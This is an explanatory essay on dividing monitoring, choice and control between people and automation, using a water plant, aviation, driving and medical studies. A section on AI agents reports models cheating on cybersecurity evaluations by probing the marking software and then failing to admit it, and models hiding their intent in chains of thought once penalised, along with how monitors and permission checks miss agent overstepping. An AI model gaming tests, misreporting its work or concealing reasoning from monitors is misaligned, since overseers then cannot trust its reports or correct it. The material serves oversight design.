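The designer cannot directly use a number from any of these studies. The average taus describe how conditions ranked in experiments on other tasks, so a correlation of −0.34 can't be used to estimate how many extra hours of badly dosed water a failure would cause. The designer can still set out the trade-off with the plant's own estimates and see which ones matter.

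Suppose that in a normal year the chlorine is outside its proper range for 20 hours if the software only advises, and for 5 hours if it acts. When the software fails, an operator who has been setting the pump takes one hour to bring the chlorine back, and one who has been watching takes four. Automation that acts therefore saves 15 hours a year but costs three more per failure. It is worth having if there are fewer failures than

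routine hours saved per year ÷ (extra hours per failure × how much worse those hours are)

If every hour of bad dosing is equally harmful, the limit is 15 ÷ 3, or five failures a year. But badly dosed water is likely to be further from the target during a failure than on an ordinary night. If an hour of it during a failure is ten times as harmful, the limit drops to one failure every two years.

The software has run for eleven months without a failure. If failures come at random, a system that averages three failures a year still has about a 6% chance of doing that. The record makes five failures a year very unlikely but is only weak evidence against one a year. So whether the software should advise or act depends on how bad a failure would be, which the designer can change.

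The automatic outlet valve makes the hours after a failure less harmful, because the town draws on the storage tanks while the operator works. If it cuts the harm of each hour from ten times that of an ordinary hour to twice, the limit rises to 15 ÷ 6, or 2.5 failures a year. The weekly hour of manual dosing should shorten the recovery. If it halves the four hours to two, and uses 5 of the 15 hours saved, the limit is 10 ÷ 2, or five failures a year. The plant's record makes that many very unlikely. Both measures let the plant keep most of the routine gain, while returning to software that only advises would lose all of it.

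The research does help in deciding what to practise in the weekly hour. Endsley and Kaber's results suggest practising how to carry out actions, and the meta-analysis suggests practising how to choose them. The operator should therefore work out the dose and adjust the pump with the software's recommendation hidden. The air traffic control experiment suggests also hiding the analyser display in some sessions, so that the operator relies on hand tests.

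These sessions also give the plant its own evidence about operators' skill. Each week, a supervisor can record how far the chlorine strays from 0.8, how long the operator takes to correct it, and the state of the river. If corrections take longer over time in similar river conditions, the two-hour recovery time in the calculation is too short.

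## Assigning the monitoring

The operator at the water plant sets the dose by hand for one hour a week. The software sets it for the other 167 hours, and the monitoring needed in those hours consists of two jobs, watching the process (knowing the state of the water) and watching the automation (knowing the state of the software).

Either the chlorine level or the software that controls it can have a problem while the other looks fine. In a bad storm, the chlorine may fall even though the software is working as its designers intended. In a dry week, the software may freeze and leave the pump at its last speed, but the chlorine may stay near 0.8 for hours by luck. An operator who looks only at the chlorine would not notice the freeze until the river changed.

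| | Watching the water | Watching the software |
|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong | Too little or too much chlorine | Frozen readings, wrong mode, wrong target, dose at its maximum |
| Information needed | A measurement the software does not use, the trend over several hours, the state of the river | Time of the last reading, mode, dose compared with the maximum, who last changed the target |
| What a machine does well | Compares every reading with the limits | Detects a missing signal within seconds |
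| What a person can add | Tests a sample, looks at the river, asks the technician | Judges whether the software suits tonight's conditions |

At the plant, the operator could have set the pump while software watched the chlorine and raised an alarm. Instead, the managers had software set the pump and the operator watch the chlorine. Organisations often divide the work this way, which leaves a person to watch for hours for something that hardly ever happens. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would judge such an arrangement by what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect.

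The screen can also show the person how the software arrived at its dose. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from a program that was right three times in four. When the screen also showed which conditions the program had considered and how they affected each plan, the students judged the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. Telling them whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident brought no overall gain; when confidence was low, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice. Several earlier studies found that showing the reasoning also made people more likely to agree, so it does not guarantee a careful check. For the plant, this favours showing the river data and the calculated chlorine demand beside the dose rather than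 "90% confident".

### Why people miss rare events

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed targets. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small steps and report the occasional double step. In a two-hour session, they missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement and have since found it in people who monitor semi-automated trains and industrial processes or watch computer networks for intruders.

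Complacency is a different problem that affects busy people, who check an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that it harms performance, from two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe the design in detail, in a study of 24 adults.

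Each person did two tasks by hand, keeping a drifting target centred with a joystick and keeping two fuel tanks at the right level. Software did a third task, watching four gauges and correcting any that went out of range. There were 16 such faults in every ten minutes. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The experimenters told everyone that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also told them to focus on the two manual tasks.

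Half the participants had software with constant reliability, which caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of them and nine for the others. For the other half, the number alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but from the second block on, people with variable software caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. In the constant group, whether the software caught 14 faults or nine made no significant difference. When the experimenters switched the software off without warning for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

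The researchers' explanation is that people whose software had constant reliability formed an early opinion of it and stopped revising that opinion. In the 1993 paper, people monitored the gauges very well when that was their only task, however reliable the software was. Their monitoring suffered because other tasks competed for their attention, and a reminder to be careful does not reduce that competition.

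The volunteers had ten minutes' practice and nothing at stake, but conditions at the plant are less favourable in one respect. Even the better software in the experiment missed a fault about every five minutes, while the dosing software has run for eleven months without a failure. Its reliability has been constant, and the operator has a dozen other things on the screen. Removing those would help with complacency but would leave the operator staring at a steady reading, which is the problem Mackworth studied.

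### What an alarm's accuracy hides

People get bored when they monitor a process, so the usual remedy is to have an alarm do it. Suppose the plant buys an alarm that checks the chlorine every 15 minutes, catches 99% of faults, and sounds falsely on 1% of normal checks. Faults are present at only one check in 1,000, which makes them rarer than in the earlier comparison of operator and software.

In 100,000 checks, which take nearly three years, there are 100 faults and 99,900 normal readings. The alarm catches 99 of the faults and sounds falsely 999 times. The share of alarms that are real is

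(0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 0.09

or 9%. The alarm is wrong on only one check in 100, but faults are ten times rarer than that, so its mistakes outnumber them.

This means about one alarm a day, with ten false alarms for each real one. An operator who has tested the water ten times and found nothing wrong will walk more slowly to the eleventh test, or silence the alarm and finish a phone call. When the alarm does not sound, the water is fine in all but one of 98,902 checks. Operators therefore learn to doubt the alarm when it sounds and to trust it completely when it doesn't. Both habits are reasonable, but the first delays the response to a real fault, and the second means that nobody finds the fault the alarm missed.

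The plant can change the threshold, meaning how abnormal a reading must be to set off the alarm. The rates below are invented, and the hours assume one 15-minute hand test per alarm.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms real | Hours of hand tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sensitive | 99.9% | 5% | 0.1 | 4,995 | 2% | 1,274 |
| Sensitive | 99% | 1% | 1 | 999 | 9% | 275 |
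| Strict | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 47% | 47 |
| Very strict | 70% | 0.01% | 30 | 10 | 88% | 20 |

With a sensitive setting, a person has to sort the alarms, and with a strict one, they have to find the faults that trigger no alarm. The strict setting cuts the hours from 275 to 47, but the 47 hours include no time for finding the ten missed faults, because nobody has been assigned to look for them.

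A second check partly solves this problem. If the hand test is also right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the alarm's, then when both indicate a fault, there is one 91% of the time. The operator can keep the sensitive setting, run the hand test when the alarm goes off, and wake the manager only if the test also indicates a fault.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with an operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in 2019.

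Uber had assigned the operator to watch the road and take over in an emergency, and also to monitor the driving system on a screen in the centre of the car and flag events for the engineers. Until October 2017, Uber had put two people in each car and divided these jobs between them. On the night of the crash, the lone operator spent about a third of the trip looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the impact.

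The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because the engineers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it lost the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact.

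The software then did nothing for one second, as Uber had designed it to. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had the software wait while it confirmed the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning during that second, and a sound came 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test system was driving, to keep the two from interfering with each other.

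In the terms of the alarm table, the engineers chose a strict setting, which left the operator to handle rare emergencies that the software missed. That might have been defensible if the system had alerted the operator when the sensors first detected something they could not identify, but the alert came too late for the operator to respond.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

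### Drivers who supervise their own cars

Drivers of SAE Level 2 cars have a similar job but less training. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combines 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, that compared manual driving with Level 2 driving in 1,482 people in total. It reports effects in standard units, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

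| What changed under Level 2 | Effect | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | 0.51 more | Consistent with chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases |
| Side tasks, in simulators | 0.76 more | Only three samples |
| Side tasks, on real roads | 0.11 more | Could be chance |

Supervising the car was on average no less work than driving it, yet drivers looked away more while supervising. Reaction-time tests suggested slightly more load under automation, while drivers' own ratings tended to suggest less and varied a great deal between studies. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers get bored and look for something to do. This is plausible, but the pooled data do not test it. In two of the road studies, drivers with experience of the system gave more attention to side tasks while it was on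 than when driving by hand, as one would expect if complacency grows with use.

The result on gaze is the most reliable of the three because it is the only one without signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to leave out null results.

Driver-monitoring cameras measure gaze. American guidelines on in-car devices treat a single glance away of more than two seconds, or a total of more than twelve seconds for a task, as distracting, and a camera can time both. It can't detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated systems, including how well they check that the driver is paying attention. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. The ratings show that many carmakers had built weak monitoring, but they don't show that cameras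 reduce crashes. That has to be inferred from drivers looking up sooner.

The Tempe car had a camera pointed at the operator, but according to the NTSB, Uber rarely reviewed the recordings afterwards. A camera helps only if a person or system responds to the footage while the operator is still looking down, so monitoring the operator is another function to assign.

### What a person can see of an AI agent

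Overseeing AI agents also involves both jobs. Watching the process means checking the results, such as whether the code works and the files are intact. Watching the automation means checking the agent's conduct, including whether it kept to its instructions and permissions. A person can check this using the record of the agent's actions and their outputs, ordinary security and network logs, and often the chain of thought, which is text the model generates while working through a problem.

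AI systems usually produce more output than people can read. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, 10,000 lines would take 25 hours. Organisations therefore commonly have one AI model monitor another and pass suspicious cases to a person.

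Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show that a good result can hide bad conduct. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the institute ran five leading models through 475 runs each, and all five cheated in some, for instance by looking up answers online or probing the software that marked them. When asked afterwards, the models both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought were not a reliable guide either, since some models wrote almost nothing at the step where they cheated.

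AISI caught the cheating with an AI monitor and manual review. It adjusted the monitor repeatedly to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats its counts of cheating as a minimum. The plant had the same threshold problem, but AISI, unlike the plant, assigned somebody to look for the misses.

The record may also become less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, tracked the properties that allow monitors to catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening in the newest models, some faster than the researchers had expected. Developers can make this worse. OpenAI found that penalising a model for writing about misbehaviour in its chain of thought did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught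 the model to hide its intent.

An organisation that relies on reading an agent's reasoning should therefore also have a check that does not depend on that reasoning, such as limits on what the agent can reach or a test of its output that the agent has never seen. It also has to re-estimate what the monitor misses whenever the model changes, because the old estimate was for a different system.

### Choices open to the designer

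Shorter watches directly address the vigilance decrement, but a 20-minute limit would split a twelve-hour shift into 36 watches and require at least two operators. The plant can avoid this with a five-minute check every hour, which takes one hour per shift. Even in the storm, the chlorine takes four hours to fall from its target to the legal minimum, so the operator has several chances to notice. Periodic checks would not have worked in Tempe, where the whole emergency lasted under six seconds.

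The operator's hourly check will become a glance unless it involves doing something. The operator could write down the expected reading before looking at the actual one, which requires knowing the dose and the state of the river. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into the scans of real bags so that screeners see their rare target more often. Similarly, a supervisor at the plant could occasionally put a false low reading on the operator's display without changing the one the software uses. This would provide the benefit of variable reliability from the 1993 experiment without making the dosing less reliable. Alternating between manual and automatic work may also help. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people did three tasks, one of which switched between manual and automatic every ten minutes. Automating that task improved their performance on some of the other work,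 though the improvement shrank with practice, and they did no worse when they resumed doing it manually.

A machine monitor with human checks suits faults that develop without obvious signs. The plant could install a second analyser and an alarm that sounds whenever the two readings differ by more than 0.1. The operator's hand test then checks both analysers. The second analyser has to be independent of the first, which it is not if the technician calibrates both with the same bottle of test solution.

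Where a missed fault would be serious, it is better to use a system that becomes safe without anybody watching. The plant already has most of such a system, since the outlet valve closes when the reading reaches 0.45 unless the operator cancels. But the valve depends on an analyser that can drift, so it should act on the lower reading of the two analysers, and also close if readings stop for ten minutes. These changes will cause a few unnecessary closures, which the storage tanks can cover.

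That leaves the hand test, which an operator can forget. The operator enters the result in the software, which calls the plant manager if there is no result an hour into the shift.

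## Assigning the choice among options

Once the operator knows that the dose is at its maximum and the chlorine is still falling, the next step is to choose whether to raise the dose above the maximum, slow the flow, or close the outlet valve and supply the town from the storage tanks. The table shows five ways to divide that choice between the operator and the software. The times come from the plant's allocation table, which allows ten minutes to list the options and ten to choose.

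| Design | What the person must know | Time the person needs | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person lists the options and picks one | How the plant responds to each measure | 20 minutes | Forgetting an option, or taking the first that comes to mind |
| Software lists, person picks | How to compare the options | 10 minutes | Overlooking an option that is not on the list |
| Software recommends one | Enough to recognise a bad recommendation | 10 minutes to check it, seconds to accept it | Accepting it unchecked |
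| Software acts on consent | The same, and what happens if nobody answers | The same | Approving out of habit, or leaving the request unanswered |
| Software acts unless vetoed | The same, and when the time runs out | The same, before the deadline | Missing the notice, so that silence counts as agreement |

The software does more in each successive row, but the person needs to know almost as much. To judge whether closing the valve is right, the operator has to compare it with slowing the flow, and that comparison is most of the work of choosing. A recommendation therefore saves time mainly when the operator skips the comparison. Feng and colleagues think that leaving the planning to the user of an AI agent suits high-stakes work that requires expertise and work in which the user is building a skill.

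A veto also depends on the person finding out in time. The operator has 30 minutes to cancel the valve's closure and needs 15 of them for a hand test, so they have to see the notice within the first 15 minutes. An operator who relied on the hourly check would see it in time for only about one closure in four, so the notice needs a loud alarm.

### Describing the situation or recommending an action

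Advisory software can describe the situation and leave the choice to the person, or it can recommend an action. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared these two approaches in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, a study of pilots whose aircraft were icing up. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, and pilots often cannot see the tail. In a survey for the same project, 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it.

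In the experiment, 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches in a simulator. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tail and four had none. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what action to take. The displays were right 70% of the time.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), whose report on the wider project Sarter co-wrote, give the stall rates. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. At 70% reliability, that averages out at

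0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89 = 39%

so the aid did more harm than good overall. On these figures, which are rough because there were so few pilots, an aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even.

Wrong information did the most harm when it appeared on the command display and when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better than command displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for emergencies such as a stall, when a pilot who must act immediately may be better off with a command that is sometimes wrong.

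Making the aid more reliable may not solve the problem. In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 people decide which friendly unit should engage which enemy target in a military simulation. Their software was right either 60% or 80% of the time. One version only organised the information, while three others gave increasingly specific advice. When the software was right 80% of the time, its mistakes reduced accuracy more with the advice versions than with the information version. At 60%, mistakes reduced accuracy with both kinds. This is probably because people check advice less as it becomes more reliable, so each remaining mistake does more damage. If so, the icing aid would need to be right more than 83% of the time.

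People can also judge advice better if they see what it is based on. *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* reports that when software for reassigning military surveillance equipment showed the mission factors behind its recommendations, people coped better with its errors. The water plant operator still has 90 minutes after the alarm, more time than a pilot has in a stall. The software should therefore list the possible measures with the river and tank data for each, without marking one as the best.

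### Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alarm, instead of checking for oneself. A pilot who follows a wrong automated command makes an error of commission. An operator who ignores cloudy water because no alarm has sounded makes an error of omission. Complacency concerns how often people look, but automation bias can also affect someone who is looking at the evidence.

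*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
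|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists, who had the mammogram in front of them, lost 37 percentage points. The experimenters invented the suggestions, and 30% of the later ones were wrong, so the results can't predict losses in a clinic. The figures measure how strongly people respond to what they believe is AI advice.

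*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which training doctors in the weaknesses of AI did not protect them from its errors. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

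Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

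The gap is an average over six cases, only three of which had wrong advice. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on each was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so, unlike the icing experiment, it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

### Approving an AI agent's plans and actions

AI agents usually present their advice as a plan or a request to do something. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people should check the plan, the actions or both. In a simulation, 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights. The agent, built on the now old model GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table shows how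 often the result was correct.

| | Agent acts alone | User checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plans alone | 54% | 53% |
| User edits the plan | 47% | 56% |

These averages do not differ significantly, but they hide differences between tasks. In a currency exchange task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent would carry out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept that plan got a correct result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. In an alarm clock task, the plan was already correct, and letting people edit it cut the success rate from 95% to 75% when the agent then acted alone.

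For a trip to Japan, the agent had a correct plan but often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Letting people check each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, so most people still missed the mistake or failed to correct it.

Three of the six plans were flawed, and between 79% and 97% of the participants who could not edit them trusted each one. Taking part in planning or execution was more work and did not make people better at recognising which plans and results to trust. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled participants. Newer models write better plans, so a user today is more likely to be reviewing something that is already right, as the people with the alarm clock were.

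Asking people to approve single actions has an even worse record. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic, which published both, attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

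A high approval rate does not prove that people aren't reading the requests. If 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Measuring how good reviewers are requires testing them on requests known to be harmful. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding job without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing.

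The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses a second AI model to judge each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic published this study to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers were not protecting their own files, and people with something to lose may do better. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Even if careful users caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

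### What a reviewer is worth

Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals a day, 1% of them harmful, and a person spends 30 seconds on each. The review takes 100 minutes a day. The share of all proposals that are harmful and get through is

share harmful × (1 − share of harmful proposals the reviewer catches)

A reviewer who catches 80% lets through 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2%, while one who catches 30% lets through 0.7%. The last two rows below use the catch rates from Anthropic's study.

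| Share caught | Harmful proposals caught per day | Harmful proposals let through per day | Review time per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 63 minutes |
| 30% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 hours |
| 13.6% | 0.27 | 1.73 | 6.1 hours |
| 5% | 0.1 | 1.9 | 16.7 hours |

The review takes 100 minutes in every row. At 80%, it is worth doing if a harmful proposal would do more harm than losing about an hour of the reviewer's time, as deleting almost any database would. At 5%, the harm has to outweigh the loss of two working days, and the organisation may also have dropped other safeguards because it believes that a person is checking.

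Adding a person to a good automatic check may achieve little. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught only six commands that the automatic check had missed. Blocking a command when either objected would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automatic check alone. People might do better if they reviewed only the few requests that the software was unsure about, since they would have more time and less reason to be bored.

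### Does required review give false assurance?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that such policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. When the assumption is false, he says, the policy makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so an agency adopts it, and the agency can then avoid accountability for the damage because a person signed off on each decision.

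Wilson and colleagues apply the argument to the phrase "human in the loop" and call its misuse "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They argue that most decision systems contain no loop. In a remotely controlled robot, sensor readings travel to the controller and instructions travel back to the motors, so a person can be part of the loop. In a decision system, such as one that assesses loan applications, information comes in from many sources and the decision does not normally go back to them. They do find a loop where people's corrections help a machine to learn, but its purpose is training, not oversight. They add that GDPR rights against automated decisions depend on the decision being "solely" automated, so an organisation benefits from being able to name a human who was involved.

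The point about loops holds for loans but not for every system. The plant has a loop, because each dose changes the next reading. An AI agent has one too, because it sees the result of every action before choosing the next. When Claude Code's automatic check refuses an action, it sends the refusal back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way. A human refusal can work the same way. The loop metaphor is accurate for these systems, but the person in the loop may still review badly.

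Green's point is harder to answer, because the evidence from radiologists, doctors and programmers supports it. One reply is that EU rules already require more than formal approval, since overseers must be competent and have the authority to change the outcome. But meeting these conditions does not guarantee a good review, because a competent radiologist with full authority can still follow a wrong suggestion.

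Poor results from one kind of review do not mean that every kind fails. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Some of those refusals must be matters of taste, but people who refuse that many plans are evidently reading them. Removing the reviewer also removes someone who could notice an unanticipated problem.

Green still wants algorithms supervised. He would have agencies justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. This seems right, and it would apply equally well to a company with an AI agent. The evidence would have to include the share of bad proposals that reviewers catch, which few organisations measure.

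### Improving the review

Reviewers can make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, so that they have something to compare it with. In a 2021 study with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. As a group, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so users may well switch them off if they can.

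At the water plant, the manager has to approve any dose above the maximum. Before the software shows its figure, the manager could enter the highest dose they would accept given the river data. If the software's figure is higher, the manager has a reason to call the operator. This takes a few minutes, which the plant can spare even in a storm.

An independent second opinion can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) repeated the design of the Pakistani trial with 72 doctors trained in AI and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The rating was the average of judgements by three AI models from different families. The doctors who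 saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain. The traffic light also depends on the other models not making the same mistake. The researchers inserted the errors in the trial by hand, which probably made them easier for other models to spot than a mistake that all models tend to make.

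Reviewers may do better with fewer and larger choices. In the 100 minutes spent on 200 proposals, a reviewer could instead give 20 plans five minutes each. The refusal rates for Claude Code suggest that people pay more attention to plans. But the trip to Japan shows that a correct plan can still go wrong in the execution, so the individual actions also need checking, which software can do without getting tired.

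Claude Code's automatic check allows actions it classifies as safe, blocks those it classifies as risky, and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In tests from early 2026, it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

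The check is not given the agent's explanations, so they cannot sway its decision. Including them, along with the outputs of the agent's tools, made the check worse at catching overstepping by the agent. People may react differently, since students judged advice about unmanned vehicles better when they could see the conditions behind it. A sensible compromise is to show a human reviewer the evidence and the proposed action first, then the agent's argument for the action.

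An organisation can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting errors. If it counts only the harmful proposals its reviewers caught, it does not know how many they missed. Suppose a supervisor adds one harmless fake to the 200 proposals a reviewer checks each working day. If the reviewer catches 16 of the 20 or so fakes they see in a month, the estimated catch rate is 80%, and the true rate is probably between 56% and 94%. That range is wide, but it rules out 30%. Checking the fakes takes the reviewer ten minutes a month. The supervisor should tell reviewers that fakes exist, and refusing a fake must not trigger any real consequences.

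This works less well for the plant manager, who might get five requests a year for a dose above the maximum. Twenty fake requests would equal four years of real ones. One fake every few months would still be useful practice, but measuring reliably how often the manager catches fakes would take years. The plant therefore needs a limit that does not depend on the manager's judgement. The engineers could set a ceiling, above the software's maximum but below a harmful dose, that the pump will not exceed even if the manager approves.

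## Assigning control and planning the handover

Once the manager has approved a higher dose, either the software or the operator could change the pump's speed in seconds. When the action is harder or there is less time, designers have to choose more carefully between software and a person, and plan how control will pass from one to the other.

### Person, machine or both

A machine should carry out an action when there is less time than a person needs to notice the problem and respond. Inagaki gives the example of an engine failing while an aircraft accelerates along the runway. The pilots should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, and otherwise take off and make an emergency landing. They have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and pull back the throttles. Many designers hold that a human must always have final authority. Inagaki doubts that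 argument alone can settle whether this should apply when time is so short, so he modelled the takeoff mathematically, allowing for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation.

Machines can also correct control settings that conflict. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, pulled up as soon as a ground-proximity warning sounded, but the speed brakes they had extended earlier were still out, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki suggests retracting the brakes automatically at full thrust, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting both at once.

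A person should act when the machine lacks information that the person has, or when the work maintains a skill they will need later. A plant operator who closes a valve by hand also learns whether it is stiff.

A person and a machine can act together when the person knows the goal and the machine can handle the details. Inagaki distinguishes three forms. In extension, one adds to the other's capability, as power steering does. In relief, the machine lightens the person's load, as when a car helps its driver stay in lane. In partitioning, each takes a separate part of the task, as when the driver steers while cruise control holds the speed.

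### Sharing control through forces

A lane-keeping system finds the lane markings with a camera, and a motor gently turns the steering column. The driver's hands turn the same column, so the two efforts add:

torque on the column = driver's torque + motor's torque

Suppose the motor applies 1 newton-metre for every 10 centimetres the car is off centre, up to 3 newton-metres. If the driver drifts 20 centimetres while reaching for the radio, the motor pushes the wheel back with 2 newton-metres. If the driver moves half a metre to one side to give a cyclist room, they have to hold the wheel against 3 newton-metres, which at the rim feels like lifting a bag of about 1.6 kilograms. The driver can do that with one hand, so they can always override the motor.

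The cap therefore determines who has authority. A higher cap would keep an inattentive driver in lane more reliably, but if the camera mistook a crack in the road for a lane marking, the motor could overpower an attentive driver. The force also lets the driver feel, without looking at the dashboard, that the motor is steering a different way. If a computer instead adds its correction between the steering wheel and the tyres, the driver does not feel it and may not know how much of the steering is their own.

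The operator and the dosing software could also share the pump, but the software would counteract the operator's changes. If the operator adds a little extra chlorine and the reading rises to 0.9, the software cuts its own dose until the reading is back at the target of 0.8. An operator who expects a dirty river in an hour should therefore raise the target and leave the pump to the software.

### The steps of a handover

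When control is traded, the person has to switch from another activity to the job. The table shows the steps for a Level 3 car, whose driver may look away from the road until the car signals them to take over.

| Step | What should happen | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Car recognises a limit ahead | Car misses the limit, so no warning comes |
| Warn | Sound, vibration and message | Warning comes too late, or is only a light |
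| Look | Driver puts the phone down and looks up | Driver is asleep or has their hands full |
| Understand | Driver works out speed, traffic and hazard | Driver looks at the hazard without taking it in |
| Act | Driver steers or brakes | Driver swerves, brakes too hard or does the wrong thing |
| Stabilise | Car is steady and the driver is fully in charge | Car wanders while the driver catches up |

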